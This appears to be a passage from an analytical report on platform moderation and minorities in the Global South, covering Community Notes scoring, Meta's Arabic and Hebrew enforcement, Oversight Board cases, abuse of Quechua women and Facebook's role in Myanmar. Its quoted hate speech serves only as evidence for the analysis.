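In a hypothetical country, raters divide evenly between two parties. Party A's supporters have a factor of +1, Party B's have −1, the overall mean is 0.5, and all rater intercepts are zero. If 95% of A's supporters but only 5% of B's find a note helpful, a note factor of 0.45 explains the whole difference. The model predicts 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 for A and 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 for B. The note intercept is therefore zero, and the note stays hidden. Recruiting more of A's supporters to rate it would not help much, because the model already predicts their approval. If 95% of both parties find the note helpful, the note factor is zero, the intercept is 0.45, and the note appears.

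This protects each party from the other, but it may not protect a small minority from both.

### A false rumour about a 2% minority

Suppose that each party supplies 49% of the raters and the Chakma supply 2%, with no leaning towards either party. A post repeats the rumour that the Chakma eat human flesh. One contributor writes a note correcting it, and another writes a note that falsely cites the police as confirming it. The table uses invented shares of raters who find each note helpful:

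| Note | Party A | Party B | Chakma | All raters | Note intercept | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of one party's false claim | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | No |
| Correction of the rumour | 30% | 30% | 100% | 31% | −0.19 | No |
| False note supporting the rumour | 95% | 95% | 0% | 93% | 0.43 | Yes |

The model hides the true note and publishes the false one because supporters of both parties agree, which it counts as agreement across the main divide. But almost everyone who agrees is Bengali, and the relevant disagreement is between Bengalis and Chakma. Adding a second factor for that disagreement would improve the predictions for only 2% of raters, so software that looks for the best overall fit is unlikely to find one.

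The designers could require an ethnic factor and give the two groups equal weight. The false note's average helpfulness rating would then be 47.5%, for an intercept of about −0.03, and it would stay hidden. But the correction would average only 65%, for an intercept of 0.15, which is also too low for it to be shown. The change would let the Chakma block hostile notes, but they would still need many more Bengalis to find the correction helpful before it could be published.

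The example is close to a worst case. If 95% of both parties accepted the correction, it would appear without any special protection for the Chakma. If one party defended the Chakma and the other attacked them, the model would probably publish neither note. The real system also penalises large values when it fits the model and applies further checks. Both steps hold back notes that would pass in this simplified version.

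But some rumours about minorities have support across party lines, especially when they concern religion. Rifat and colleagues describe a common pattern in Bangladesh in which someone uses a fake Hindu profile to insult the holy books of Islam, and mobs then attack Hindu homes and places of worship. A note explaining that the profile is fake would need approval from Muslim raters while many of them believed that a Hindu had just insulted their faith.

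### Few notes in the languages of the Global South

Such a note would also have to appear quickly, because a mob can gather within hours. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025), a nonprofit research group, examined 1.76 million notes on X from January 2021 to March 2025 and found that more than 90% had not reached the public. In 2025, notes that did appear took an average of 14 days. The published share of English notes fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while that of Spanish notes rose from 3.6% to 7.1%.

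South Asian languages had far fewer notes. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025), a US research group, found only about 1,700 notes in Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Tamil and Nepali among some 1.85 million on X. Only a few dozen of the 1,700 had become visible. Many South Asians write notes in English, so the count understates how often people correct posts from the region. But an English note is little help to someone who read a rumour in Bengali and doesn't know English.

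The share of notes that a platform publishes is an incomplete measure of quality, because many unpublished notes are wrong, insulting or unnecessary. It would be better to sample false posts in each language and count how many got an accurate note within a day.

Meta's trial of notes in Spanish-speaking countries could produce better evidence for Latin America. At the American rate of 0.036 published notes per contributor, 10,000 contributors would produce about 360 notes in a year and a half. Even if the trial succeeded in Spanish, Quechua speakers would need enough contributors of their own to write and judge notes in Quechua.

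X began letting AI programs draft notes in July 2025, but people still rate them. This could greatly increase the number of notes in Bengali, but a shortage of Bengali raters would still delay them, and the same majority would rate the drafts.

Notes also can't deal with the rhyme about "upajati" never becoming friends, because it contains no factual claim to correct. It would have to be removed under the hate speech rules.

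### Safeguards against the majority

Several changes could limit a majority's power over these decisions, but few have had much testing where it matters most:

| Safeguard | How it works | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging reports | Many complaints about a post lead to one review | Attackers can report many different posts | In use at Facebook, but with little public evidence on mass reporting |
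| Reporter reputation | Reports count for more if a user's earlier ones were correct | Past errors by reviewers lower the scores of minority users | Little public testing |
| Minority seats | A group reserves places for minority moderators | The others can outvote them | Apparently untested in the Global South |
| Juries | A small panel of users decides a case | A random panel rarely includes a small minority | Small experiments |
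| Agreement across groups | A note needs support from people who usually disagree | The model may miss the divide that matters | Large-scale use on X and Meta, mainly outside the Global South |

Reporter reputation is attractive because platforms don't have to judge whether people coordinated. Someone who repeatedly files false complaints gradually loses influence. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit obviously unfounded notices, and then to stop processing their notices for a time.

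The platform's mistakes can distort these scores. If the Chakma woman correctly reports ten slurs and reviewers who don't know the word reject eight of the reports, her measured accuracy is 20%. A Bengali user who reports abuse that reviewers understand might score 90%. If the platform weighted reports by these scores, her next report would count for less than a quarter as much as the Bengali user's. A platform could avoid much of this by lowering someone's score only after a person who knows the language and the community has rechecked a sample of the rejected reports.

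Reserving seats for minorities would address their shortage in moderation bodies, which Sultana and colleagues note. One Chakma among five moderators can explain a slur, but the other four can still overrule her. She would have more influence if any decision to keep or remove a post about the Chakma required approval from at least one Chakma moderator. Moderators could abuse that power, for instance to delete criticism of a Chakma politician, so users would need a way to appeal. One seat also can't represent everyone. A Chakma man might dismiss abuse of Chakma women, and no Chakma moderator could speak for the Garo.

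Naming these moderators would expose them to harassment, but hiding their names would make users suspicious, as users of Bengali Quora were. A reasonable compromise is for the platform to verify the moderators' identities and publish the team's make-up without names.

Researchers have studied juries more. Sultana and colleagues mention proposals for jury decisions, blind voting and deliberation as ways to make moderation more democratic. In *Digital Juries*, Fan and Zhang (2020) tested small online juries in an exploratory experiment, and participants considered them fairer than platforms' usual moderation. This suggests that juries can make moderation seem more legitimate, but a jury that most people consider fair can still misjudge a slur against a minority.

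A jury of 12 drawn at random from all users would have no member of a 2% minority 78% of the time (0.98¹²). Reserving two places for that minority would guarantee that somebody on the jury knew the group's experience, but in a simple vote the two could still be outvoted ten to two.

Discussion can matter more than how many seats a minority has. In the Tigray study, a single person who knew the context sometimes persuaded the whole panel. But those panellists all knew the conflict closely and had worked together for months, so Bengali strangers might listen less to a lone Chakma juror. Having everyone vote privately first would at least record her view before the others could talk her out of it.

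Juries are too slow to review every comment under a photo, but they could decide how moderators should treat a disputed word. A platform could test juries with and without reserved seats, and with and without discussion, by giving them all the same 200 disputed posts. A separate group of Chakma and Bengali experts could then judge the results.

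## Deciding removals and appeals evenly

A survivor may post a photo of a massacre as evidence, and an attacker may post the same photo to gloat. A filter that judges only the image will treat the two posts alike, and so may a hurried reviewer. People under attack have more such photos to post and more slurs to quote, so a ban that applies equally to everyone can remove much more of what they say. Some attackers also hold political office, which gives a platform reasons to treat them leniently.

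### Evidence of killings in Nigeria

Kojah, Toyama and Haimson (2025) studied how moderation affects members of Nigeria's ethnic minorities who document violence against their communities. Sena Kojah, a former journalist from the Egun minority, interviewed nine journalists, activists, politicians and lawyers in 2023 and observed their posts on Facebook and X. *The Burden of Bearing Witness* (Kojah, Thach and colleagues, 2026) presents some of these users' stories alongside cases from Venezuela and the United States.

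Reuben, a community leader in Southern Kaduna, photographed two victims of ethnic violence at a camp for displaced people. Facebook suspended him for showing nudity. The researchers think the photo probably showed scantily dressed children, since families often reach the camps with nothing. Alheri, an organiser from the same area with about 14,000 Facebook followers, got a nudity warning for posting a picture of an injured man in hospital wearing only boxer shorts. From then on she covered injuries with smiley emojis, which hid what she was trying to show.

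Facebook also removed a post in which Reuben joked that Nigerians are crazy. It called this racial profiling, although he is Nigerian himself.

Makut, a local politician, experienced the opposite error. He posted on X after attackers killed a senator at a mass burial for villagers who had died in an earlier attack. Commenters replied in Hausa, a language spoken by about 88 million people in West Africa. They said they were happy about it and wrote "let them be killed more". According to Makut, X left the comments up. He believed people wrote in Hausa to avoid moderation, and wondered why X couldn't use its translation software to find hate.

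These stories are credible, but the users were guessing at the platforms' reasons. The camp photo may have broken a sensible rule, since pictures of undressed children can spread far beyond the people who meant to help them. The removals also happened on Facebook, while the hateful comments stayed up on X. Reuben posts pictures of corpses on X because he finds it more permissive, which may also be why the comments under Makut's post weren't removed. So although the same population suffered both errors, these cases don't show that any one platform made both.

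### Should platforms protect these posts as an archive?

Kojah, Toyama and Haimson propose "social justice archive moderation", in which platforms recognise when marginalised people are using their accounts to keep a record of abuses, and moderate those posts with that purpose in mind.

Reuben has little access to Nigeria's mainstream media, and many of the villagers Alheri helps have no phones. By 2019 officials had counted more than 12,000 displaced people in one local government area of Southern Kaduna, and they had not finished counting. Alheri's posts are partly appeals for medical help, so removing them can deprive her community of money as well as attention.

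The Venezuelan case shows that when such posts stay up, even people who share the cause may need protection from them. Renaldo, an emigrant in the United States, posted violent images on Facebook to convince American friends that people were dying in Venezuela. His friends thanked him, but his Venezuelan relatives were shocked, and an uncle asked him to stop because a teenage cousin could see the posts. Another emigrant, Mercedes, agreed with her spouse to use a rare emoji to mark messages that the other should not open.

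Incitement is a harder problem. Reuben attributes the attacks on his community to Fulani herdsmen or to the state. The Fulani are an ethnic group of many millions, most of whom have nothing to do with the killings. A picture of dead children with a caption blaming "the Fulani" could be both a record of a crime and a call for revenge. A platform could protect the picture and still apply its hate speech rules to the caption, but it would need reviewers who can judge the caption.

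People could also abuse the protection. The user who posted the video of two beaten men in Nigeria could have claimed to be documenting a crime while exposing the victims to more violence. A government could present propaganda as an archive. Someone would have to decide who counts as an archivist and whether the people in the pictures have agreed to appear.

Much of this becomes easier if platforms treat storing a post and showing it as separate decisions. Meta (2024) said it had finished building a way for international courts and similar bodies to ask it to keep relevant data for longer. That preserves evidence without distributing it, but only if an investigator knows what to ask for, and it does not help with Alheri's appeals. When people need to see a post, a platform could add a warning screen, hide it from minors and stop recommending it to strangers. It could also remove a borderline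 picture without penalising the account. The proposal seems persuasive on preserving evidence and on milder penalties, but much less so on letting graphic posts circulate freely.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

The most detailed comparison of how one company treated two groups concerns Meta during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. The violence began with protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem and grew to include Hamas rocket attacks and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. After the Oversight Board asked for an independent examination of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, Meta commissioned one from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy and business network, which published its findings in September 2022.

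BSR interviewed Meta staff and affected people, examined internal data, and reviewed individual removals and account restrictions. It found both kinds of error in both languages, but in different proportions:

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| More common error, compared with the other language | Wrongful removal, even per user | Violating posts left up |
| Filter for hostile speech | Yes, but probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic | None |
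| Reviewers | May not have known the dialect of the post | Knew the language and context, but some had left just before the crisis |
| Rules on terrorist groups | Affected much ordinary politics, because Hamas governs Gaza | Civil society groups said violent Israeli groups were missing from Meta's list |

Some of these causes reinforced one another. Meta trained its Arabic filter on reviewers' decisions, so the filter probably learned their misreadings of Palestinian Arabic. Meta had too few reviewers in either language, and on the busiest days cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number.

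US law restricts American companies' dealings with groups that the government lists as terrorist, and those lists focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. Meta's rules on dangerous organisations went further than the law by forbidding praise of such groups, even for what they did as a government. A Gazan who praised Hamas for repairing a road could therefore break the rules, while an Israeli who praised a minister for the same thing would not. Violations carried especially heavy penalties.

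A worker at an outsourcing company mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a block list after taking terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although many people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

Meta did not know how much violating content people in Israel and Palestine were posting, or how much its moderation missed. BSR therefore could not adjust for how often speakers of each language broke the rules, or calculate full error rates. The finding is still convincing, mainly because the causes would explain it. Running a hostile speech filter in only one of two languages would tend to produce this pattern whatever the staff intended.

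### Was the bias intentional?

BSR identified several instances of unintentional bias at Meta, in which rules and processes that looked neutral had worse effects on Palestinians and Arabic speakers. It found no evidence that Meta or its employees had set out to harm or favour any group.

Digital and human rights groups welcomed the review but disagreed on this point. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), they described Meta's treatment of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate" censorship and said they had called for an independent review for years.

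The two sides seem to mean different things by intent. BSR looked for hostility towards a group, and relied partly on interviews with Meta's staff, who would be unlikely to admit to it. The rights groups were also judging how Meta had responded to years of complaints. A company can create a bias by accident and then choose not to spend money on removing it. Meta's actions after 2022 are therefore better evidence of its priorities than BSR's interviews.

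### What Meta changed

BSR made 21 recommendations, and Meta published yearly updates until December 2025:

| Problem in 2021 | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| No Hebrew filter for hostile speech | Launched one by September 2022 |
| Outsourced staff could add terms to block lists | Internal teams now have to approve them |
| Wrongful removals led to account penalties | From 2023, limits on posting to Facebook began at the seventh strike instead of the second |
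| Broad ban on "praise" of listed groups | Narrowed to "glorification" in January 2024, with more room for political discussion |
| Arabic posts reached reviewers who didn't know the dialect | System that prioritises suitable reviewers, from November 2024 |
| Vague explanations of penalties | No further action |
| No count of hate by the group it targets | No further action |

In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented. Meta said it was already doing four of these before the review, which leaves 12. Its "complete" label also includes recommendations it had promised to implement only in part.

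Some of the 12 were substantial. Routing by dialect directly addresses one of the causes BSR suspected, though it took more than two years. Meta says it expects fewer errors as a result but gives no before-and-after figures. It also said in its 2023 update that it would not publish the internal guidance reviewers use to interpret its rules.

In October 2024 a group of organisations wrote to Meta that its action had been insufficient, complaining that it removed too many posts about Palestine and moderated hostile speech in Hebrew poorly (ARTICLE 19, *Israel and Palestine*, 2024). By then Meta had lowered its threshold for removing comments in the Palestinian territory, which made wrongful removals more likely while the company was working through recommendations meant to prevent them.

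### The word "shaheed"

Arabic speakers use "shaheed", or "martyr", for someone who dies carrying out an attack, but also for a child who dies in an airstrike. Meta treated any use of the word for a person on its list of dangerous individuals as praise, and removed the post. It could therefore remove a Gazan journalist's report of a Hamas official's death for using the customary word.

In February 2023 Meta asked the Oversight Board whether it should keep this rule. SMEX writes that the company offered three options and that the Board chose the most lenient, which allows the word as long as the post contains no praise or signals of violence. The Board delayed its opinion after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, to make sure its advice suited the new situation. In the opinion, published in March 2024, it called Meta's approach "overbroad" and said it disproportionately restricted free expression,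 as MediaNama (2024) reported.

CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, warned in *Shaheed* (2024) that a looser rule could spread content that supports terrorism, and urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing its other rules. The request for resources is reasonable, because a ban on a word is easy to automate, but deciding whether a post honours a killer or mourns a neighbour takes someone who knows the dialect and the news.

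Meta first said it was assessing whether the Board's recommendations were feasible, and by September 2024 it had committed to implementing them in full. SMEX criticised Meta's response as vague and noted that the company still refused to publish its list of dangerous organisations and individuals. Without that list, users can't always know whose death they have to describe carefully.

Under a related rule, Meta still removes "unclear references" to the most dangerous groups and people on its list if the user's intent isn't clear. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that Meta's similar wording on hateful ideologies also covers posts that don't glorify anything. Such a rule rarely matters to someone in Oslo, but one of these groups runs the government in Gaza, so people there have to keep explaining that they are not praising it.

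### Politicians who break the rules

In August 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook had been reluctant to apply its hate speech rules to several politicians from India's ruling party, the BJP. According to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, one of them had promoted deadly violence against Rohingya refugees and urged people to vandalise mosques. Current and former employees told the newspaper that Facebook's head of public policy in India had opposed punishing him because acting against the ruling party would hurt the company's business there.

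Facebook replied that it enforced its rules worldwide regardless of party. A spokesman acknowledged that the executive had raised the political consequences, but said this was not the only reason the politician was still on the platform. Facebook banned the politician a few weeks after the story appeared.

The reply confirms that political consequences were discussed in a decision about hate speech, but not that they determined the outcome. The timing of the ban suggests that publicity also had an influence. Part of the problem was that the executive who managed relations with the government also had a say in moderating its politicians. A company can separate those jobs without writing new rules.

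Poor review, as well as favouritism, must have contributed to the anti-Muslim hate on Facebook in India. APC, a network of digital rights organisations, describes a 2024 investigation that submitted 22 hateful ads in five languages to Meta. Meta approved 14 of them, and three more after minor changes, though nobody at Meta had a political reason to protect them. In 2022 APC and more than 20 other organisations asked Meta to publish the full human rights assessment it had commissioned on India, which could have shown how much each cause contributed.

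Enforcing the rules against a powerful speaker can provoke government retaliation. On June 2, 2021, Twitter deleted a post in which Nigeria's president, Muhammadu Buhari, seemed to threaten violence, and suspended his account for 12 hours. Freedom House (2021) reported that the government blocked Twitter three days later. The block lasted seven months and cut off ordinary Nigerians, including people who used Twitter to document attacks. Companies have more to fear from a president than from a village organiser, but that doesn't excuse leaving threats up.

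Prominent users have also had better protection from mistaken removals. Under Meta's cross-check programme, which the Oversight Board examined in 2022, some well-known users' posts got extra review before Meta removed them. Extra review makes sense for posts that are easy to misjudge, such as Alheri's hospital photo. Meta could choose accounts for extra review by how often reviewers had wrongly removed their posts, rather than by fame or commercial importance.

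### How an appeal works

People without such protection have to correct mistakes afterwards. On Facebook and Instagram, an appeal goes through up to six steps:

1. Meta notifies the user that it has removed a post and names the rule.
2. The user asks for another review. Someone who reported a post can often do the same if Meta leaves it up.
3. Software or a person decides again. If Meta reverses a removal, it restores the post and cancels the strike.
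4. If Meta stands by its decision, the user has 15 days to apply to the Oversight Board.
5. The Board selects a few cases. Meta looks at these again and sometimes admits a mistake, which the Board may publish as a short "summary decision". Otherwise a panel can review the case in full.
6. Meta has to follow the ruling on the post itself. The Board's recommendations about rules are only advice.

Fewer users remain at each step toward an appeal. At the time of BSR's review, Meta didn't tell users when it reduced the visibility of their posts, so they couldn't appeal. Users who are notified still have to understand the notice, believe an appeal is worth the trouble, and feel safe drawing attention to the post.

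When some groups appeal less often than others, their wrongful penalties last longer. BSR found that strikes from mistaken removals stayed on the accounts of people who hadn't appealed. Suppose Meta wrongly gives 100 strikes to each of two groups, and 80% of appeals succeed. If the first group appeals half of its strikes and the second appeals only a tenth, the first keeps 60 wrongful strikes and the second keeps 92. Allowing more strikes before a penalty, as Facebook did in 2023, helps people who never appeal. Better explanations would help more of them appeal, but Meta decided in 2025 to prioritize other work.

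According to *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, the Board can't review Meta's decisions to comply with local law, the ranking of posts in the news feed, or political advertising. A user whose post Meta removes because a government invoked a national law therefore can't take that decision to the Board.

People in the European Union can also take disputes to the certified bodies that the Digital Services Act created, while the Chakma woman in Bangladesh has only Meta and the Board. *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance* (Chu, 2026) compares the Board with those bodies.

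### What 147 Oversight Board decisions show

The Board publishes its reasoning, so researchers can check whether it treats languages differently. Chala (2026), in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, analysed 147 of its decisions from 2020 to 2025:

| | English | Non-English |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 93 | 54 |
| Ended in a summary decision | 49% | 28% |
| Went to full review | 51% | 72% |
| Meta's decision overturned after full review | 64% | 73% |

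The difference in procedure was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the difference in outcome was not (p = 0.43). Overturn rates after full review also did not differ significantly between the Global South and elsewhere. Chala left summary decisions out of that comparison because Meta had already reversed its own decision in 60 of the 61 cases.

The Journal of Online Trust and Safety's *Special Issue on Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World* (2026), which includes the article, describes the procedural difference as a structural advantage for English. It may be one, since users whose posts Meta restores immediately don't have to wait for a panel. But full reviews produce detailed reasoning and recommendations that can help other users, so a Kenyan case might achieve more by taking the slower route.

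The difference may also come partly from how Chala sorted the cases. Of the 93 cases Chala counted as English, only 18 were definitely in English. The Board's pages didn't identify the language of the other 75. Chala argues that this makes any language difference look smaller than it is, which is true if the missing labels are spread evenly. But summary decisions are short, and if they mention the language less often than full decisions do, the sorting alone would create a difference of this kind.

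The similar outcomes are also weak evidence of equal treatment, because only 72 fully reviewed cases had a clear result. A sample that small can reliably detect only gaps of about 30 percentage points or more.

Because the Board chooses its cases, its overturn rate is weak evidence of how well Meta decided the millions the Board never saw. Suppose Meta wrongly decides 5% of appealed English posts and 20% of appealed Bengali ones. If the Board picks the cases that look most doubtful or important, it could overturn 70% in both languages, and its record would not show the difference.

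The Board seems to select cases to correct a regional imbalance in appeals. Most appeals come from North America and Europe, but 80 of the 147 cases concerned the Global South, 45 the Global North, and the rest both. The cases are less balanced by subject. Hate speech, dangerous organisations and incitement account for about 70% of the cases with a labelled policy, while bullying and harassment rarely appear. The Board's decisions may therefore do little for women whose abusers attack them personally without mentioning a protected group.

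### Comparing both error rates

Removal totals are the easiest figures to compare, but they can hide unequal enforcement. In this invented example, each group has written 100,000 posts:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Members' posts that broke no rule | 99,000 | 99,800 |
| Of these, wrongly removed | 400 (0.4%) | 900 (0.9%) |
| Hateful attacks on members | 400 | 400 |
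| Of these, wrongly left up | 120 (30%) | 320 (80%) |

The platform was more than twice as likely to remove an acceptable post by a member of Group B as one by a member of the other group, and it left up most of the attacks on Group B's members. The totals hide this because both groups lost 1,000 posts. Totals can also suggest unequal treatment where there is none. If one group posts more spam, a platform that makes no mistakes will remove more of that group's posts. Twitter's removal rates by language are hard to interpret for the same reason.

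The rate of wrongful removals counts posts by a group's members, while the rate of missed attacks counts posts by anyone about them. Comparing error rates by language can obscure this difference. In May 2021, a missed Hebrew post calling for violence against Arabs harmed Palestinians or Arab Israelis, not Hebrew speakers in general. The failure to moderate Hebrew and the excessive removal of Arabic could therefore both harm Palestinians, although a table of error rates by language would list them separately.

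For each group, a platform should report how often it wrongly removes posts and how often it misses hate speech, because it can improve one rate by making the other worse. Hartmann and colleagues likewise treat the two errors as separate harms, since wrongful removals silence people and missed hate speech leaves them less safe.

To calculate either rate, people who know the language and the group would have to judge a random sample of posts, including removed posts and posts that nobody reported or appealed. For the second rate, Meta would also have to record whom each hateful post attacks. BSR recommended in 2022 that Meta develop a way to do this. Meta spent three years assessing whether it was feasible, then dropped the work in 2025, citing limited resources.

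## Assessing the harm to users and communities

Error rates count wrong decisions but don't measure how much harm each one does. A missed post with a man's name, photo and workplace can help a mob find him, which is far worse than the few hours of distress a missed insult may cause.

Much of the harm comes from the abuser and would happen under good moderation too. Even if Meta deleted the slur under the Chakma woman's photo within an hour, she might already have read it. Moderation adds to the harm if it leaves the comment up for her classmates to see, deletes her reply, or leads her to believe that reporting is pointless. She may then stop posting, as some minority users in Bangladesh have.

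These claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The abuse hurt her | Her own account, or a comparison with similar women who were not attacked |
| Leaving it up made things worse | Similar attacks that a platform removed quickly and slowly |
| A wrongful removal cost her something | Her audience, income or appeals for help before and after |
| Abuse drives women out of public life | Participation over time, including women who have left |
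| Online hate led to violence | What the attackers saw, or attack rates in places with more and less exposure |
| Better moderation would have prevented violence | Attack rates before and after a change in moderation |

Most research in the Global South consists of interviews and surveys. These can show that abuse hurts people and how they respond, but they rarely separate the abuser's share of the harm from the platform's. For the Nigerian video of two beaten men, measuring the platform's share would require counting the views after Meta's first mistaken review. The harm from wrongful removals is just as hard to trace. Someone may have gone without a blood donor when Facebook deleted the Bangladeshi health group, but the interview with the group's moderator can't show whether that happened.

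Long exposure to hate speech is easier to document. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* followed 232 Facebook posts that international law would allow or require a state to restrict. Facebook deleted half of them while the group was monitoring them, but most of the rest stayed up even after the group reported them and appealed.

### Quechua women in the Andes

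*Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (Thakur, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of abuse that combines ethnicity, gender and language. It examines how people treat Quechua women online, using comments on the accounts of six women influencers and the survey and interviews from Thakur's earlier report, *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media* (2025), which was part of the four-language project by Elswah and colleagues.

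Two advocacy groups surveyed 161 Quechua speakers, mostly in Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia, who used social media at least several times a week. The groups used a convenience sample, surveying people they could reach rather than selecting them at random. About 85% of respondents had a university degree, so the results provide little evidence about rural women with less schooling.

Women were more concerned about hate speech than men (median 5 versus 4 on a five-point scale, p = 0.02). Women and men were about equally likely to have reported something to a platform, but among those who described what they had reported, 11 of 40 women (27.5%) and 2 of 44 men (4.5%) mentioned sexual content or harassment. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005), but it could mean that women see more of this material, that they are more willing to report it, or both. Reports of fraud and misinformation,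 or of attacks on Quechua language and culture, did not differ significantly between women and men.

Thakur also drew on 15 interviews with six women and nine men, including creators, moderators, language activists and academics. One activist described followers who told a woman that her traditional skirt was too short and that she didn't represent Quechua women. He also said racist comments about Quechua being a dying language had discouraged a creator he knew. A woman who makes videos said she blocks certain words herself because platforms restrict them in Spanish and English but not in Quechua. Her unpaid moderation work is one of the clearer examples of a burden that the platform adds to the abuse.

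Some comments attacked several identities at once. One, in Spanish, asked whether "this little Indian woman" was crazy and complained that she spoke very poorly. Another, in Quechua, told a creator that she was talking nonsense "with a dog's mouth", an insult to her credibility. Spanish speakers abused the women for using Quechua at all, while other Quechua speakers abused them for how they used it or how they dressed.

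It is much less clear how common such comments were. Thakur collected 28,625 comments on videos from 2025, five accounts being on TikTok and one on YouTube, and used a classifier to sort them. He had trained it on English and Spanish posts, mostly from Twitter, and its scores were weak:

| Category | Precision in testing | Recall in testing | Flagged, all comments | Flagged, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
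| Misogynistic threats | 71% | 81% | 3,591 | 1,119 |
| Objectification | 23% | 21% | 357 | 0 |
| Stereotyping and dominance | 43% | 37% | 244 | 34 |
| Hate speech | 43% | 43% | 96 | 0 |
| Denial of inequality | 31% | 69% | 66 | 16 |
| Sexual harassment | 29% | 38% | 12 | 0 |

The classifier flagged 15.3% of all comments. Thakur doubted that it could handle Quechua, so his strict version kept only the 19,879 comments in Spanish and English, and only flags with at least 70% confidence. The share of comments flagged then fell to 5.9%. The strict version flagged no hate speech or sexual harassment, but this doesn't mean that there was none, since the classifier was bad at recognising both and may seldom have been confident about either. The strict version also leaves out the Quechua comments, which platforms probably moderate worst.

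Even the figure for threats is doubtful. In testing, 22% of the comments were threats, and the classifier wrongly flagged about 9.5% of the rest. If its error rates were the same on the influencers' comments, only about 4% of those comments were threats, and roughly three out of four flags were wrong. The category was also very broad, including "Shut up!" and many questions about where a woman lived. A stranger who keeps asking that may be frightening, but a fan from the same province could ask it innocently.

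The comments came only from women's accounts. Without Quechua men or Spanish-speaking women for comparison, the study can't show how much of the abuse was due to each part of the women's identity. The sample also lacked comments that platforms had already removed. The interviews and the wording of the comments are good evidence that racial, sexual and linguistic abuse overlap, but the percentages are best treated as a sign that there is plenty to study.

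Thakur argues that platforms should give historically oppressed groups more protection rather than identical treatment. This seems right for staffing and research, where equal spending per post would leave moderation in Quechua far behind. It is less obvious that a rule should forbid a remark to one group and allow it to another, and his evidence doesn't address that.

### Family reputation, health and work

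Earlier research in South Asia found that the damage often reaches a woman through her family. *They Don't Leave Us Alone Anywhere We Go* (Sambasivan, Batool and colleagues, 2019) studied the experiences of 199 women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh and drew on interviews with six nonprofit staff. Most of the women regularly dealt with abuse, mainly cyberstalking, impersonation, and leaks of personal photos or messages. They described emotional harm, damage to their reputations, and in some cases physical or sexual violence.

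Where a family's honour depends on how its daughters behave, a fake profile can harm a woman even if everyone around her learns that it is fake. Relatives may blame her for having had a photo online, or take away her phone. The women mostly relied on friends, relatives and other informal help, and seldom on the platforms' tools or the police. Even if a platform deleted the fake profile within a week, the family might already have judged her.

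Later surveys give some idea of how often women withdraw. *Alternate Realities, Alternate Internets* (2020), by the African research group Pollicy, surveyed 3,306 women in five African countries. About 28% had experienced online violence. Of the responses women described, roughly 15% involved deleting or deactivating an account and 12% giving up a digital service. BehanBox's *Virtual sexual violence is everywhere from chat rooms to webinars* (2023) found milder withdrawal among women and queer people in their twenties in India. Most became a little more cautious or left particular platforms, but none considered leaving the internet.

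The best figures on how online violence affects work concern journalists. *The Chilling* reports a 2020 survey for UNESCO in which 73% of 714 women journalists worldwide said they had experienced online violence. Mental health effects were the most common consequence, named by 26%. Thirty per cent said they censored themselves on social media, 11% had missed work, and 4% had quit their jobs. Missed work and resignations roughly indicate lost income, which the survey did not estimate.

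UN Women's *Tipping Point* (2025) surveyed 641 women activists, journalists and human rights defenders in 119 countries. Of these, 70% had experienced online violence in their work, and 41% reported offline harm they linked to it. Among the journalists, the share reporting such harm was about twice that in the 2020 survey. The two surveys reached different women and neither drew a random sample, so the difference may not reflect a real increase.

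Surveys like these can overstate harm because women with bad experiences have more reason to answer, or understate it because online surveys miss women who have left the internet. They also don't show whether a woman stopped posting because of the abuse or because a platform ignored her reports. A platform could test the effect of its own response by reviewing a random selection of women's reports faster and comparing how many of those women were still posting six months later with how many of the others were.

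### Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began attacking Rohingya villages and drove hundreds of thousands of people into Bangladesh. For most internet users in Myanmar, Facebook was more or less the whole internet. A 2013 Facebook post, found by Reuters and later quoted by Amnesty International, urged people to fight the Rohingya "the way Hitler did the Jews". Johnson (2026) reports in *Myanmar's Rohingya People Called 'Muslim Dogs' Before Attacks, ICJ Hears* that a soldier promised in an August 2017 Facebook video to "clear the villages where those animals live".

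Myanmar's military ran a hate campaign against the Rohingya on Facebook. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), examined 43 pages from July to December 2017 and traced them to a covert military network. The pages carried more than 10,000 hateful posts, according to Rohingya Vision's *IIMM announces Myanmar military's spread of anti-Rohingya hate speech*, and one post drew over 200 comments calling for the Rohingya to be shot, killed or expelled. Dawn (2024) reported that the campaign continued while soldiers burned villages, and that several pages often published identical material, sometimes within minutes of each other. Facebook could have detected this duplication without understanding Burmese.

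David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told Reuters that he had warned Facebook staff in May 2015 that their platform could play the part radio had played in Rwanda's genocide. Reuters also reported that the company had two reviewers who could read Burmese in early 2015. By mid-2018 it had about 60 through a contractor in Kuala Lumpur, or one for every 300,000 users in Myanmar.

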